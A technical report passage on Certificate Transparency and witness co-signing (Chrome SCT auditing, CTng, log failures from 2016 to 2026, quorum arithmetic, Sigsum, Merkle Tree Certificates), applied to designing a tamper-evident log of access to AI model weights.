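Chrome first audited SCTs only for users who had agreed to share extra security data with Google. DeBlasio (2021), in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, announced a plan to include everyone who had not turned off Safe Browsing, Chrome's protection against dangerous sites. Users with enhanced protection send full reports for a sample of connections. For those on the default setting, the source code published by Chromium (2021), the open-source project behind Chrome, sets out a more private procedure:

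1. Chrome selects about one in 10,000 cases for auditing. It picks one of the certificate's SCTs at random and skips it if it is on a list of popular SCTs that Google supplies.
2. It waits until the log's maximum merge delay has passed and Google has had time to copy the new entries.
3. It computes the hash that the entry should have in the log's tree and sends Google the first 20 bits, without cookies.
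4. Google returns the remaining part of every hash it knows that starts with those 20 bits.
5. Chrome looks for its own hash among them. If it finds a match, it stops.
6. If Google should know the entry but doesn't, Chrome uploads the certificate, the SCT and the website's name.

The lookup is called k-anonymous because Google can narrow the SCT down only to a group of k candidates that share the prefix. There are about a million 20-bit prefixes, each shared by many certificates. But Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, observed that more than 95% of page loads go to the million most popular domains, and calculated that the effective group might therefore contain only two candidates. DeBlasio accepted that the team had overlooked this, but considered the loss of privacy small because Chrome does these lookups so rarely.

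If an attacker blocks the report, Chrome retries the failed request up to 15 times over about five days. An attacker might also try to disguise the certificate. Ritter, who had worked on the gossip draft, warned in the 2021 discussion that if Google shortened the hashes too much, an attacker could generate SCTs until one matched a known hash. The published code compares the whole remainder of the hash, which makes such a match infeasible.

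The sampling rate is a more serious limit. If an attacker uses a false certificate against 100 people with Chrome's default settings, and each browser makes one sampling decision, the chance that any of them audits it is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. With 1,000 victims the chance is about 10%. An attack on 300,000 people, roughly the number of internet addresses in the DigiNotar case, would produce about 30 audits.

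DeBlasio told Lehmkuhl that the auditor was not effective against a targeted attack but worked well for finding unintended failures. The auditor had recently found SCTs that the log Sabre 2025h1 had failed to honour in time. To protect privacy, Chrome limits each browser to three full reports under the default setting. It also turns auditing off in Incognito mode (Chromium, 2020). Heimberger suggests in *SCT Auditing* using private information retrieval, a way to look up a database record without revealing which one. DeBlasio thought this would add little unless it let Chrome detect an individual false certificate with high probability.

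The procedure catches a split view if Google has received the version without the false certificate, because the lookup fails. If an operator shows the certificate to Google but hides it from other monitors, the lookup succeeds, and Google has to compare its copy with theirs or recognize the certificate as false itself. Chrome also relies on Google to answer the lookup honestly and act on the reports. Stark and Thompson acknowledged this dependence in *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (2020). They were content to keep trusting Google's staff because they mainly wanted to free CAs from Chrome's earlier rule that every certificate have an SCT from a Google log, which they hoped auditing would make unnecessary.

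### CTng

Kong and colleagues designed CTng so that browsers would not have to trust any single log operator, CA or browser maker. In CTng, monitors have the added job of agreeing on each log's checkpoint before browsers will use it.

Log operators build a separate tree for each period, such as a day, and send every monitor the checkpoint and the new certificates. Each monitor forwards the checkpoint to the others, waits long enough for any conflicting one to arrive, and signs it if none does. In the earlier example, a monitor that received M would forward it and soon receive V from another monitor. Neither would sign, and the two checkpoints would prove that the operator had cheated. Monitors can also jointly accuse an operator that sends nothing.

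The CA puts an inclusion proof in the certificate in place of SCTs. Browsers download the jointly signed checkpoints once per period and use them to verify the proof, so they don't reveal to anyone which sites they visit. They also learn from the same download which certificates CAs have revoked.

CTng assumes that at most f monitors are dishonest, out of at least 2f + 1. A checkpoint needs f + 1 signatures, so at least one honest monitor has signed it. The design also assumes limits on how far clocks drift and how long messages take. Its security depends on these limits. If an attacker could delay messages between honest monitors for longer than the waiting time, one might sign M while another signed V. The dishonest monitors could then sign both, giving each the f + 1 signatures it needs.

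With 32 monitors and 400,000 new certificates an hour, the prototype took 32.77 seconds to reach agreement when set to tolerate three dishonest monitors. When set to tolerate eight, it took 67.11 seconds, or 34.51 seconds with a coding method that splits the data among monitors. With a period of one day, each browser would download 249 kilobytes a day. The inclusion proof and related data would add 780 bytes to a certificate, compared with 222 bytes for two SCTs of the smaller common type.

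CTng brings back the delay that SCTs were invented to avoid. A website must wait for the next tree to get its certificate, and Kong and colleagues guarantee that browsers will accept the certificate only after slightly more than two periods. That is about two days with daily trees, or 20 minutes with the ten-minute period used in their experiments. Shorter periods would remove most of this delay, but browsers would have to fetch updates far more often than in the daily measurements. Kong and colleagues tested the system with synthetic data on virtual machines, and have not yet completed a full formal proof of its security.

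### A log that few people see

No deliberate split view in Certificate Transparency appears to be on the public record. The log failures that Educated Guesswork lists were accidents, and the known forks also came from faulty operation. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because an operator who deceived a single victim could still pass Google's tests. But attackers have had easier methods. Whoever intercepted jabber.ru's traffic, for example, used publicly logged certificates from an honest CA.

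An AI developer's weight-access log would be more vulnerable to this attack than a Certificate Transparency log. Kong and colleagues count 13 organizations that run monitors for Certificate Transparency, and anyone else can download a checkpoint and compare it with theirs. A confidential log might have only a regulator, an auditor and an insurer as readers. The developer could give the regulator a tree that omits the record of an unauthorized model copy and the insurer a tree that includes it, with valid proofs for both.

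The readers could expose this by comparing checkpoints, but only if the developer doesn't control how they communicate. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) examines this problem in messaging services, where a dishonest server can show two users different records and alter the messages they send to compare them. Digital signatures don't fully solve it, because a user who loses a phone needs a new key, and the server can distribute a fake one. Kucherenko and colleagues conclude that users need some communication outside the server. Their protocol minimizes this by having users' contacts confirm new keys, but it assumes that everyone is online in every round.

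If a log has only three readers, they can check that they were shown the same history without an elaborate system. A regulator, for example, could telephone the insurer and read out the top hash. The developer could also publish its checkpoints, which reveal the number of entries but not their contents, or have outside witnesses co-sign them. Without such arrangements, each reader might hold the only copy of its checkpoint outside the company and not know who the other readers are.

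## When the logs themselves failed, 2016–2026

Operators of public certificate logs have signed conflicting histories by accident, lost certificates they had promised to add, and exposed a signing key to an attacker. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
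| Certificates with an SCT never reached the log | 6 | 6 |
| Certificates reached the log after the deadline | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Conflicting checkpoints | 4 | 4 |
| Lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry that did not match the tree | 1 | 1 |
| Compromised signing key | 1 | 1 |

Missing a deadline is less serious because the damage ends when the certificate appears in the log. Google's Aviator log was about 2.2 hours late in 2016, and a participant in *Google Aviator incident under investigation* pointed out that the delay could have hidden a false certificate for only that long.

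Ayer blamed six failures on operators signing SCTs before adding the certificates to the tree, and six on storing logs in databases. He attributed two to configuration mistakes, two to cosmic rays, which can flip a bit in a computer's memory, one each to manual administration, too few resources and a security compromise, and none to fraud by an operator. The causes of the other four are unknown, though he suspects early signing there too.

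But many of these explanations come from the operators themselves. When certificates failed to reach WoSign's log in 2017, its operator wrote in *WoSign log failure to incorporate entry within the MMD* (2017) that either someone had stolen the log's key or the program had a bug. The operator ruled out theft after checking its own servers. Outsiders could not repeat that check, and WoSign had lied to browser makers about backdating certificates only a year earlier.

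### One wrong bit in Yeti 2022

On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log, which was for certificates expiring in 2022. It computed a top hash that differed from the one DigiCert had signed. Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066, as he explained in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021).

DigiCert reported that one bit had changed before it signed the checkpoint. Ayer tested this by computing the entry's correct hash and flipping each of its 256 bits in turn. When he flipped the lowest bit of the first byte, he got a hash that was in the tree and led to the signed top hash.

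The one-bit difference is very strong evidence that nobody had swapped one certificate for another. The hashes of two different certificates are unrelated, so the chance that they differ in exactly one bit is 256 in 2²⁵⁶, or 1 in 2²⁴⁸. But this test works only for damage this small. If a fault had scrambled the whole entry, the hash would have revealed the error but not the entry's original contents.

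DigiCert could not find an entry that matched the wrong hash, and signing a corrected checkpoint would have contradicted the first one, so it made the log read-only.

### An exposed key at DigiCert

In May 2020 attackers broke into another DigiCert log, Log Server 2, through newly disclosed flaws in Salt, a program for managing servers. DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020) said the log's signing key may have been exposed, but that DigiCert did not believe anyone had misused it. DigiCert had already planned to close the log but had postponed the date after industry feedback.

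Anyone with the key could sign SCTs bearing any date for certificates that would never appear in the log. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, wrote that Chrome "cannot distinguish accidental misbehavior from intentional misbehavior" and therefore treats nearly every log incident as intentional. Chrome retired the log without trying to establish whether the attackers had copied the key.

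### Conflicting histories by mistake

The Basque CA Izenpe used the same key for a test log and its public log. Browsers identify a log by its key, so they couldn't tell the two apart. To demonstrate the problem, Edgecombe submitted a certificate to the test log and received an SCT that Chrome would accept as coming from the public one (*Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, 2016). More than three days later, the certificate was still missing from the public log.

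Izenpe replied that the test log was for internal use and that the mix-up affected only one publicly trusted precertificate. Ayer had already argued against accepting this kind of explanation, writing that letting an operator dismiss a conflicting checkpoint by saying it came from a different log "would render CT worthless". Sleevi (2016), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, accepted that the shared key was the cause but announced the log's removal anyway. Izenpe could reapply with a new key and a new address.

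On 28 February 2017, an outage at Amazon's storage service stopped the security company Venafi from backing up its log. A replacement server automatically loaded an old backup and signed a checkpoint for 90,161 entries. Venafi withdrew the checkpoint after about two minutes, but nine monitors had already fetched it. The company then restored the correct data and signed a checkpoint for 90,167 entries. Ayer reported in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (2017) that the log could not provide a valid consistency proof between the two checkpoints.

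Venafi published a timeline and the six entries missing from the mistaken tree. Ben Laurie, one of the designers of Certificate Transparency, argued against removing the log. He wrote that if every certificate was now in the log, it met "the intent of the system, if not the letter". Sleevi objected that Venafi could have signed an SCT between the two checkpoints and left the certificate out of both trees. Laurie answered, correctly, that any log operator can do this at any time.

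Ayer's argument against keeping the log was better. Every monitor that had saved the mistaken checkpoint would keep raising an alarm, so someone would have to build a way to revoke checkpoints or tell people to ignore the alarm. Laurie was probably right that nobody had hidden anything, but forgiving Venafi would have meant relying on human judgement for a property that software could otherwise check. Chrome disqualified the log, and Sleevi's *Disqualify the Venafi CT Log* set the cut-off for its SCTs at 18:42 UTC on the day of the outage.

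Three years later, the Chinese CA TrustAsia built a test system by copying its production system, then connected a test machine to production by mistake. Ayer (2020) reported the resulting fork in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs*. Kurt Roeckx, who had been saving the log's checkpoints, found one for 228,935 entries and another for 454,600, signed less than a second apart.

TrustAsia's explanation does not entirely fit this evidence. TrustAsia reported that the test machine went online at about 21:40 China time, but the smaller checkpoint is dated 20:21. Nobody in the discussion raised the discrepancy. TrustAsia may have got the time wrong, and Chrome did not need to find out, because the fork alone was enough reason to retire the log. O'Brien (2020) announced the retirement of both affected logs in *Retiring TrustAsia Log2020 and Log2021*.

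### Nessie runs out of capacity

DigiCert's Nessie 2025 log failed more slowly. DigiCert had set its storage to handle 10,000 read and write operations a second, but by March 2025 the log needed at least 20,000. Around 19 March, requests to add finished certificates, as opposed to precertificates, also tripled. The database fell behind, and staff later found entries in it that had not reached the tree after several days, according to *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025).

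Google emailed DigiCert on 17 March that its logs were missing deadlines, but the operations team said internally the next day that it had noticed no major problem. The log's own alerts showed slow responses from 20 March, but nobody acted on them until 31 March. DigiCert blamed alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear ownership. Two more of its logs, Wyvern 2025h1 and Sphinx 2025h1, ran on different software but broke down under similar pressure in the same weeks, and all three logs went out of service.

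Devon O'Brien of the Chrome team advised operators to stop accepting certificates as soon as they find a fault, and to announce it. A short interruption does much less harm than a broken promise. DigiCert's Jeremy Rowley replied that this advice was new to him.

DigiCert also warned that Yeti 2025, which ran on the same code as Nessie, might fail next. It held 1.25 billion entries, and DigiCert had tested the code only up to a billion. Chrome's engineers hoped to keep it running until July, because DigiCert had no other log for certificates expiring in the first half of the year. In July, Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* that the log had suffered unrecoverable errors.

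### Why websites kept working

The failure of one log does not invalidate a certificate, because the certificate also has an SCT from at least one other log. Suppose a website's certificate has two SCTs from January 2025, one from Nessie and one from a Google log. Chrome requires at least one SCT from a log it still accepts, and the Google log provides that. Nessie's SCT still counts towards Chrome's minimum of two, because it predates the log's retirement. The certificate therefore works until it expires, unless the Google log fails too.

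Chrome accepted SCTs from DigiCert's Log Server 2 dated up to the log's retirement date of 4 May 2020, although the attackers had got in about a day earlier. When Corey Bonnell asked why, O'Brien explained that the retirement date is meant to be fair to CAs, which could not have known to avoid the log, and not to show when the key was last safe. An earlier date would have broken certificates without protecting anyone, because a forged SCT was useless without a second one from a log in good standing, which would make the certificate public. Removing the log from Chrome would have made millions of certificates fail.

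This protection depends on logs failing separately. DigiCert's three logs failed together, which is a good reason for Chrome's two-operator rule. An operator also can't replace a failed log quickly, because testing and distribution take around 100 days, according to Joe DeBlasio of the Chrome team.

### Logs that store first and promise later

Static logs, a newer design, avoid the gap between promising to add a certificate and adding it. The operator holds submissions briefly, adds them to the tree in a batch, and only then returns the SCTs. CAs wait slightly longer for an SCT, but an overloaded log rejects submissions, as Tuscolo did, instead of losing them.

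The log is called static because its contents are stored in ordinary files, known as tiles, each holding 256 hashes or certificates. A full tile never changes, so an operator can keep it in cheap storage and let anyone download a copy. The older design has to search a database to answer many requests. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reported that cloud services for Let's Encrypt's older logs cost nearly seven figures a year, and that a test log had failed when its database reached a 16-terabyte limit.

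Let's Encrypt planned to stop adding to its older logs on 30 November 2025 and shut them down on 28 February 2026. By January, *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* (McPherrin, 2026) had announced the shutdown of the 2025 set. Ayer estimates that 12 to 18 of the 23 failures would not have happened if operators had waited for a stored checkpoint before returning SCTs, kept the data in tiles, and used software that catches configuration mistakes. One such program, Sunlight, does not allow two logs to run with the same key, which would have caught Izenpe's error.

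Static logs still have bugs. In the summer of 2025, Cloudflare's Raio logs were missing tiles because a code change had altered how they recovered from errors. Valenta (2025) admitted in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* that Cloudflare's monitor had detected the problem but sent no alert. That September, the Swiss network operator IPng retired its Halloumi 2026h2 log after a software bug put wrong data in two entries of the tree (van Pelt, 2025, *Retire halloumi2026h2*).

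In March 2026 another of IPng's logs, Halloumi 2026h1, began returning about as many server errors as successful responses. The database it used to spot duplicate submissions had jammed. In *halloumi2026h1 issue*, van Pelt (2026) describes a rebuild that took more than 17 hours, after which the fault returned and then disappeared on its own. The engineers had not found the cause when he last wrote. After a reboot, some of IPng's logs also briefly served old checkpoints because the web server had started before the software that signs new ones.

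Sectigo's Elephant 2026h1, an older type of log, had trouble in the same weeks. Stradling (2026), in *Elephant2026h1 outage yesterday (2026-03-24)*, attributed an outage to overloaded servers that crashed one after another. A week later, a monitor reported that it could not download one block of 256 entries. The database's index was corrupt. Sectigo spent almost 23 hours rebuilding it, but errors returned within two weeks. The errors stopped when Sectigo moved the log to another machine, according to Stradling (2026), in *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair*.

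A monitor cannot distinguish a corrupt index from an operator withholding entries. But Sectigo had already signed checkpoints that covered the block, so once it could serve the entries again, monitors could verify that they were the originals.

### "The log broke, so we restarted it"

An AI developer that wanted to hide an entry in its weight-access log could use any of these faults as an excuse. Chrome's engineers rarely have to decide whether to believe such an excuse, because they can retire a log and rely on the others. If a developer has only one log and must stop loading its models when that log fails, everyone involved will be under pressure to accept the excuse so that loading can resume. The developer could reduce this pressure by recording every access in two logs with different operators, so that it could keep loading models while one log was being repaired.

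Suppose outside witnesses last co-signed a checkpoint when the log had 39,990 entries, and entry 31,207 records an unauthorized copy of a model. If an administrator rewrote that entry, the log would no longer match the checkpoint. But the administrator could instead damage the disk, report a hardware fault, and start a new log from a "backup" that omits the entry. Every proof in the new log would pass, because the new log has no earlier checkpoints to contradict.

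A restart rule has to require the developer to keep the old log as evidence. The developer should freeze it, including the damaged parts, and give copies to its readers, encrypted if necessary. Operators of certificate logs already do something similar. *DigiCert - Shutdown old 2024 and 2025 logs* (Roos, 2026) reports that DigiCert had frozen its expired logs and published their last signed trees for several weeks before it turned them off. IPng's page about its logs still links to the entries of the retired Halloumi 2026h2 and states why that log failed.

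The new log needs a new key, so that nobody can pass off its checkpoints as the old log's. Its first entry should contain the last checkpoint the witnesses co-signed, which gives the old log's size (39,990 entries) and top hash. Readers can then recompute that hash from the frozen entries. If the developer has lost entry 31,207 but still has its hash, readers can do the calculation and see exactly which record is missing. If a copy of the record turns up elsewhere, they can check it against the saved hash. If the developer substitutes a harmless record, the recomputed top hash will not match.

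The last ten entries have no such protection, because no witness had signed a checkpoint that included them. More frequent co-signing would leave fewer entries unprotected. The key service must also withhold keys until the new log is running.

Finally, the developer should announce the break promptly and publicly, stating when it happened, which entries it affected and what evidence supports the suspected cause. Venafi did this within two days. Outsiders who have saved checkpoints can then check the developer's account against them, and regulators and investors can see how often the log breaks.

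Even a full account of a large loss may not show whether it was accidental. Ayer could confirm a one-bit error, but an administrator destroying evidence would overwrite the whole record. The rule should therefore treat any lost entry as possible tampering and require an outside investigation, starting with the storage and network counts for the hours in question.

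## How outside witnesses co-sign a log

Witnesses check each checkpoint before people rely on it, whereas gossip would have compared checkpoints afterward. A witness co-signs a checkpoint only if it extends the last one that witness signed. The log operator can then send the co-signed checkpoint with an inclusion proof, and the recipient can verify both without contacting anyone.

### From thousands of witnesses to a few

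*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposed this arrangement mainly as a defence against stolen keys. Someone who steals a log operator's signing key, as attackers may have done at DigiCert in 2020, could show a false log to one isolated victim without the operator's knowledge. If the victim's software also requires signatures from ten witnesses, the thief has to steal ten more keys or show the false log to an honest witness.

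Syta and colleagues wanted thousands of witnesses, so that no attacker could plausibly control enough of them. Collecting a separate signature from each became impractical beyond about 256, so they designed a protocol called CoSi that combines all the signatures into a single signature of about 100 bytes. On a test network with simulated delays of 200 milliseconds, 8,000 witnesses co-signed a statement in about two seconds. The largest test had 33,000 witnesses. Adding CoSi to a Certificate Transparency log server required changing only 315 lines of code.

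Today's logs use far fewer witnesses, so their operators attach separate signatures to each checkpoint. Sigsum, a free software project that makes the use of signing keys public, lets each recipient decide which witnesses' signatures count, whereas in CoSi the authority publishes the list of witnesses together with its own key.

In Sigsum's early design, witnesses fetched new checkpoints from the log at least once a minute, and a co-signed checkpoint could take five to ten minutes to appear. Under the current protocol, the log operator contacts the witnesses directly and gets the signatures in their replies. This shortens the delay, which matters for a key service that must wait for co-signatures before it releases model weights.

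### One round of co-signing

*Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, an open specification, sets out the steps for co-signing a log. Suppose a witness last signed a developer's weight-access log when it had 39,990 entries, and the developer has since added ten.

1. The log operator sends the old size, a consistency proof and the new checkpoint. The checkpoint contains the log's name, its new size of 40,000, the top hash and the operator's signature.
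2. The witness verifies the operator's signature and checks that the old size matches the last checkpoint it signed for this log. If the sizes differ, it refuses and replies with the size it has on record, so that an honest operator can try again with the right proof.
3. The witness verifies the consistency proof against the top hash it has stored and the new one. If the proof fails, the witness refuses to sign and may keep the request as possible evidence of misconduct.
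4. The witness saves the new checkpoint in place of the old one.
5. The witness returns its signature, which includes the date and time.

The witness must save the checkpoint before replying. If it replied and then crashed before saving, it could restart with the old checkpoint and sign a second, conflicting extension of it. It must also compare the new checkpoint with the stored one and save it in a single operation. Otherwise, when two requests arrive together, the slower one could overwrite a newer checkpoint with an older one.

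The witness never sees the log's entries. In this example, the consistency proof is ten hashes, or 320 bytes. Eight of them cover the 39,990 old entries and two cover the ten new ones. The witness learns the log's size and growth rate, but it can't tell whether entry 39,995 records a nightly backup or a theft, and it would sign the checkpoint in either case. It needs to store only one checkpoint for each log, so a single witness can serve thousands of logs with few resources.

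The protocol would also catch some accidents. In 2017, Venafi's server signed a checkpoint from an old backup. Witnesses who had already signed a larger tree would have refused that checkpoint, because the protocol never allows a log to shrink.

A witness's first signature for a log provides less assurance than its later ones, because a new witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare and so accepts an empty proof. *Meaning of a single cosignature?*, a post to Sigsum's mailing list, points out that the recipient of one co-signed checkpoint can't see the sequence of checkpoints behind it. If a developer replaced all its witnesses at once, it could show the new ones a rewritten log and they would sign it. Replacing them one at a time keeps enough witnesses who have signed the old history to prevent this.

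### Why the signatures carry a date

An operator can also hide an entry by showing someone an old checkpoint. Suppose entry 39,995 records an unauthorized copy of a model. The witnesses sign the checkpoint for 40,000 entries, and the key service accepts it and releases the key. The operator then keeps giving the regulator the older checkpoint for 39,990 entries. Both checkpoints belong to the same history, so comparing them would reveal no conflict.

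Sigsum (2021) called this a slow-down attack and noted that it leaves no misconduct by the log or the witnesses to prove afterwards. The remedy is to let monitors check that a checkpoint is current. Under the companion specification, *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a witness's dated signature on a checkpoint means that the checkpoint represented the largest consistent tree the witness had seen from the log at that time.

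The regulator could therefore reject any checkpoint whose co-signatures are more than ten minutes old. If the log has no new entries, the operator can ask the witnesses to sign the same checkpoint again with a new timestamp. An honest witness who has signed the tree of 40,000 entries will not sign the tree of 39,990 again with a new timestamp.

### How many signatures are enough

A quorum is the number of witnesses, out of a named set, that must sign a checkpoint. If every witness had to sign, one broken server could stop the log. But if the quorum is too small, a dishonest operator could get different witnesses to sign two conflicting histories, even if every witness was honest.

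Let n be the number of witnesses, k the quorum and f the number of dishonest witnesses. Suppose two conflicting checkpoints both reach the quorum. Together they carry at least 2k signatures, but there are only n witnesses, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both. An honest witness never signs two conflicting checkpoints, so all of these must be dishonest. The attack is therefore possible only if 2k − n ≤ f, or

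2k ≤ n + f.

When this holds, a dishonest operator can carry out the attack by getting some of the honest witnesses to sign one history and the rest to sign the other, while the f dishonest witnesses sign both.

With a quorum of 2 out of 3, one dishonest witness is enough for a log to show two conflicting histories. If the witnesses are Ann, Ben and Carl, and only Ben is dishonest, Ann and Ben can sign the history that the regulator sees while Ben and Carl sign the one that the insurer sees. With a quorum of 5 out of 7, the attack needs three dishonest witnesses, because the two histories need ten signatures in total and only dishonest witnesses will sign both. The log can also keep running with two witnesses offline.

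| Quorum | Dishonest witnesses tolerated (2k − n − 1) | Witnesses that may be offline (n − k) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 2 |

A bare majority of an odd number of witnesses, such as 3 of 5, tolerates no dishonest witnesses. Requiring 3 of 4 witnesses to sign, instead of 2 of 3, protects against one dishonest witness and still allows one to be offline, although transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* recommends an odd number.

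A dishonest witness might also refuse to sign, which has the same effect as being offline. To keep a log consistent and running despite f dishonest witnesses, the developer needs at least 3f + 1 witnesses in total, which is four if one is dishonest and seven if two are. Syta and colleagues apply the same rule to more than 3,000 witnesses, which can withstand 1,000 that collude.

The arithmetic assumes that the key service and all readers count the same witnesses and apply the same quorum. If the key service and the regulator relied on sets with no witnesses in common, no witness would see both histories. A witness restored from an old backup must count as dishonest, because it may sign a checkpoint that conflicts with one it signed after the backup was made. Witnesses that one person could order to sign must count as a single witness.

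### Comparing checkpoints after the quorum fails

Even if enough witnesses are dishonest for an operator to split a log, the honest ones may still hold evidence of the split. In the 2-of-3 example, Ann has the checkpoint shown to the regulator and Carl has the one shown to the insurer. If both checkpoints are for the same log size, together they prove misconduct.

If the checkpoints differ in size, a reader who has all the entries can compute the expected top hash at the other size and compare. The operator can't avoid detection by returning to a single history, because either Ann or Carl would refuse to co-sign the next checkpoint.

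This works as long as f is smaller than k, because each history then needs at least one honest signature. With a quorum of 5 out of 7, three or four dishonest witnesses can split the log, but comparing all seven witnesses' latest checkpoints would expose the split. Five dishonest witnesses could sign the false history by themselves. The two honest witnesses would then hold only the other version, and the split would be discovered only if someone who had received the false checkpoint shared it.

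The comparison works only if readers can get the checkpoints from the witnesses without going through the developer. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* does not specify how they would do this. It suggests that monitors may need more co-signatures than ordinary users do, and that some monitors may have to interact with witnesses directly.

### Sigsum's policy files

Sigsum is an example of how software can enforce a quorum. To publish a new version of a program, a developer signs a hash of the file and submits the signature to a Sigsum log, which records it with a hash of the developer's public key. A Sigsum log does not issue a promise to add the entry later, as a Certificate Transparency log does, so the developer waits until the entry is in the tree and witnesses have co-signed a checkpoint that covers it. The developer then publishes the program with the inclusion proof and the co-signed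 checkpoint.

Sigsum is designed for the case where an attacker controls the developer's signing key, the download server, the log and a few of the witnesses. The attacker can still sign a malicious release, but users' software will reject it unless it is logged where the developer's monitor can find it.

The user's software accepts or rejects proofs according to a policy file, which lists the public keys of logs and witnesses and sets the quorum. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) reproduces a policy for the encryption program age that required both of two witnesses. One of Sigsum's test policies requires two of three, a quorum chosen, according to its comments, for "reasonable reliability". By the arithmetic above, the age policy tolerates one dishonest witness but fails if either witness is offline. The two-of-three policy still works with one witness offline, but it can't tolerate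 a dishonest one.

Sigsum users previously had to copy policies from a release page, which was awkward and easy to get wrong. Sigsum's tools now include named policies that don't change after release, so a proof that passes today will pass later under the same name. The first production policy uses two logs and three witnesses. The witnesses belong to Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. Rudberg acknowledges that all three have the same parent company.

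A weight-access log would need a similar policy inside the key service. Anyone who could edit the policy could replace the witnesses' keys with their own, so the developer should include the policy in the software that attestation covers.

### The witnesses running today

Google's TrustFabric team, which also develops software for certificate logs, built a witness network called OmniWitness. It covered several kinds of logs, including Sigsum's and the one that records checksums for packages in the Go programming language. But the people running the witnesses struggled to keep their software and lists of logs up to date.

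The team's next version, ArmoredWitness, is a small device with open hardware and software that a custodian can plug in and leave running. It records its own firmware in a public log and checks each stage of its software at startup. According to transparency.dev, custodians have 15 of these devices, but TrustFabric is the only organization staking its reputation on them. A quorum of 10 out of 15 would tolerate four dishonest custodians, but not a faulty or malicious firmware update that reached all 15 devices.

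Other operators run witnesses on ordinary servers. Log operators used to ask each witness separately to add their logs, but they can now apply to witness-network.org, which publishes shared lists that witnesses download automatically. Sigsum has added support for these lists to its witness setup software. Most services that use them are still experimental.

| Service | What is running | Status |
|---|---|---|
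| Sigsum's first production policy | Three witnesses | Production |
| ArmoredWitness | 15 devices | In use, one organization behind them |
| Google's server witnesses | Development and staging | Production version in preparation as of April 2026 |
| IPng | Testing and staging | Production version has no launch date |
| Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* | Staging | No production witness announced |

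IPng has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second, so a single developer's log is unlikely to exceed its capacity. Reliability is less certain. Google and IPng run their test services on a best-effort basis. Geomys, which operates the Tuscolo certificate log, warns that its witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs" and that its uptime alarms don't reach anyone's phone. A developer whose key service stops when the quorum fails would need a firmer commitment than these operators offer.

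### Co-signing inside web certificates

Google plans to bring co-signing to ordinary web users in 2027 through new certificates called Merkle Tree Certificates. The main reason for the change is the large size of post-quantum signatures, which should remain secure against quantum computers. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, an IETF draft, that the signatures on a certificate and its two SCTs would take up 7,260 bytes with one of the smaller post-quantum schemes, compared with 192 bytes with a compact scheme in use today.

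Under the draft, the CA adds an entry to its own log instead of submitting a precertificate to separate logs. It then signs a checkpoint and sends it to outside cosigners, who check that the log is append-only. The finished certificate contains an inclusion proof and the cosigners' signatures. Browsers that have recently downloaded the CA's top hashes can accept a smaller version that has the inclusion proof but no signatures.

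Chrome plans to require signatures from the CA and from one mirror, a cosigner that also keeps a copy of the log. DeBlasio (2026) explains in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like* that an organization other than the CA must run the mirror, so that a failure at the CA doesn't hide a certificate from monitors. Apple's stricter policy calls for three cosignatures, according to Ivezic (2026) in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*.

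Chrome's rule would allow a split view because each certificate needs only one mirror's signature. A dishonest CA could show different histories to two honest mirrors, and Chrome would accept certificates from both histories. But the mirrors' copies are public, so monitors that read all of them would find both versions. A confidential weight-access log can't rely on public copies, so it needs a quorum large enough that any two sets of signers share at least one honest witness.

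This system is also still in testing. Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, announced a test programme in which CAs and log operators run mirrors for each other. Chrome expects each mirror to be available at least 99% of the time over 30 days and will not accept the test keys in production. Under the schedule in Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), established log operators will issue the first public certificates in early 2027, and more CAs will be admitted in the third quarter. Cloudflare's *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) announced a CA for the new certificates. Cloudflare aims to have it ready by the end of March, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026).

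### How long the signatures last

Chrome will accept Merkle Tree Certificates for at most 47 days, so their signatures only have to stay secure for that long. But investigators might need to check a weight-access log years after a theft. If someone could forge the developer's and witnesses' signatures by then, they could rewrite the log and produce backdated, co-signed checkpoints to match.

This risk has become more pressing. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms in the statement, so readers cannot tell from it whether the findings affect Ed25519, the signature scheme that many witnesses use. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not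 affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency.

Chrome had already set 15 March 2027 as the date it would stop trusting P-256, an older type of CA key (Stephanie, 2026, *Google Chrome sets March 15 deadline for major cryptographic overhaul*).

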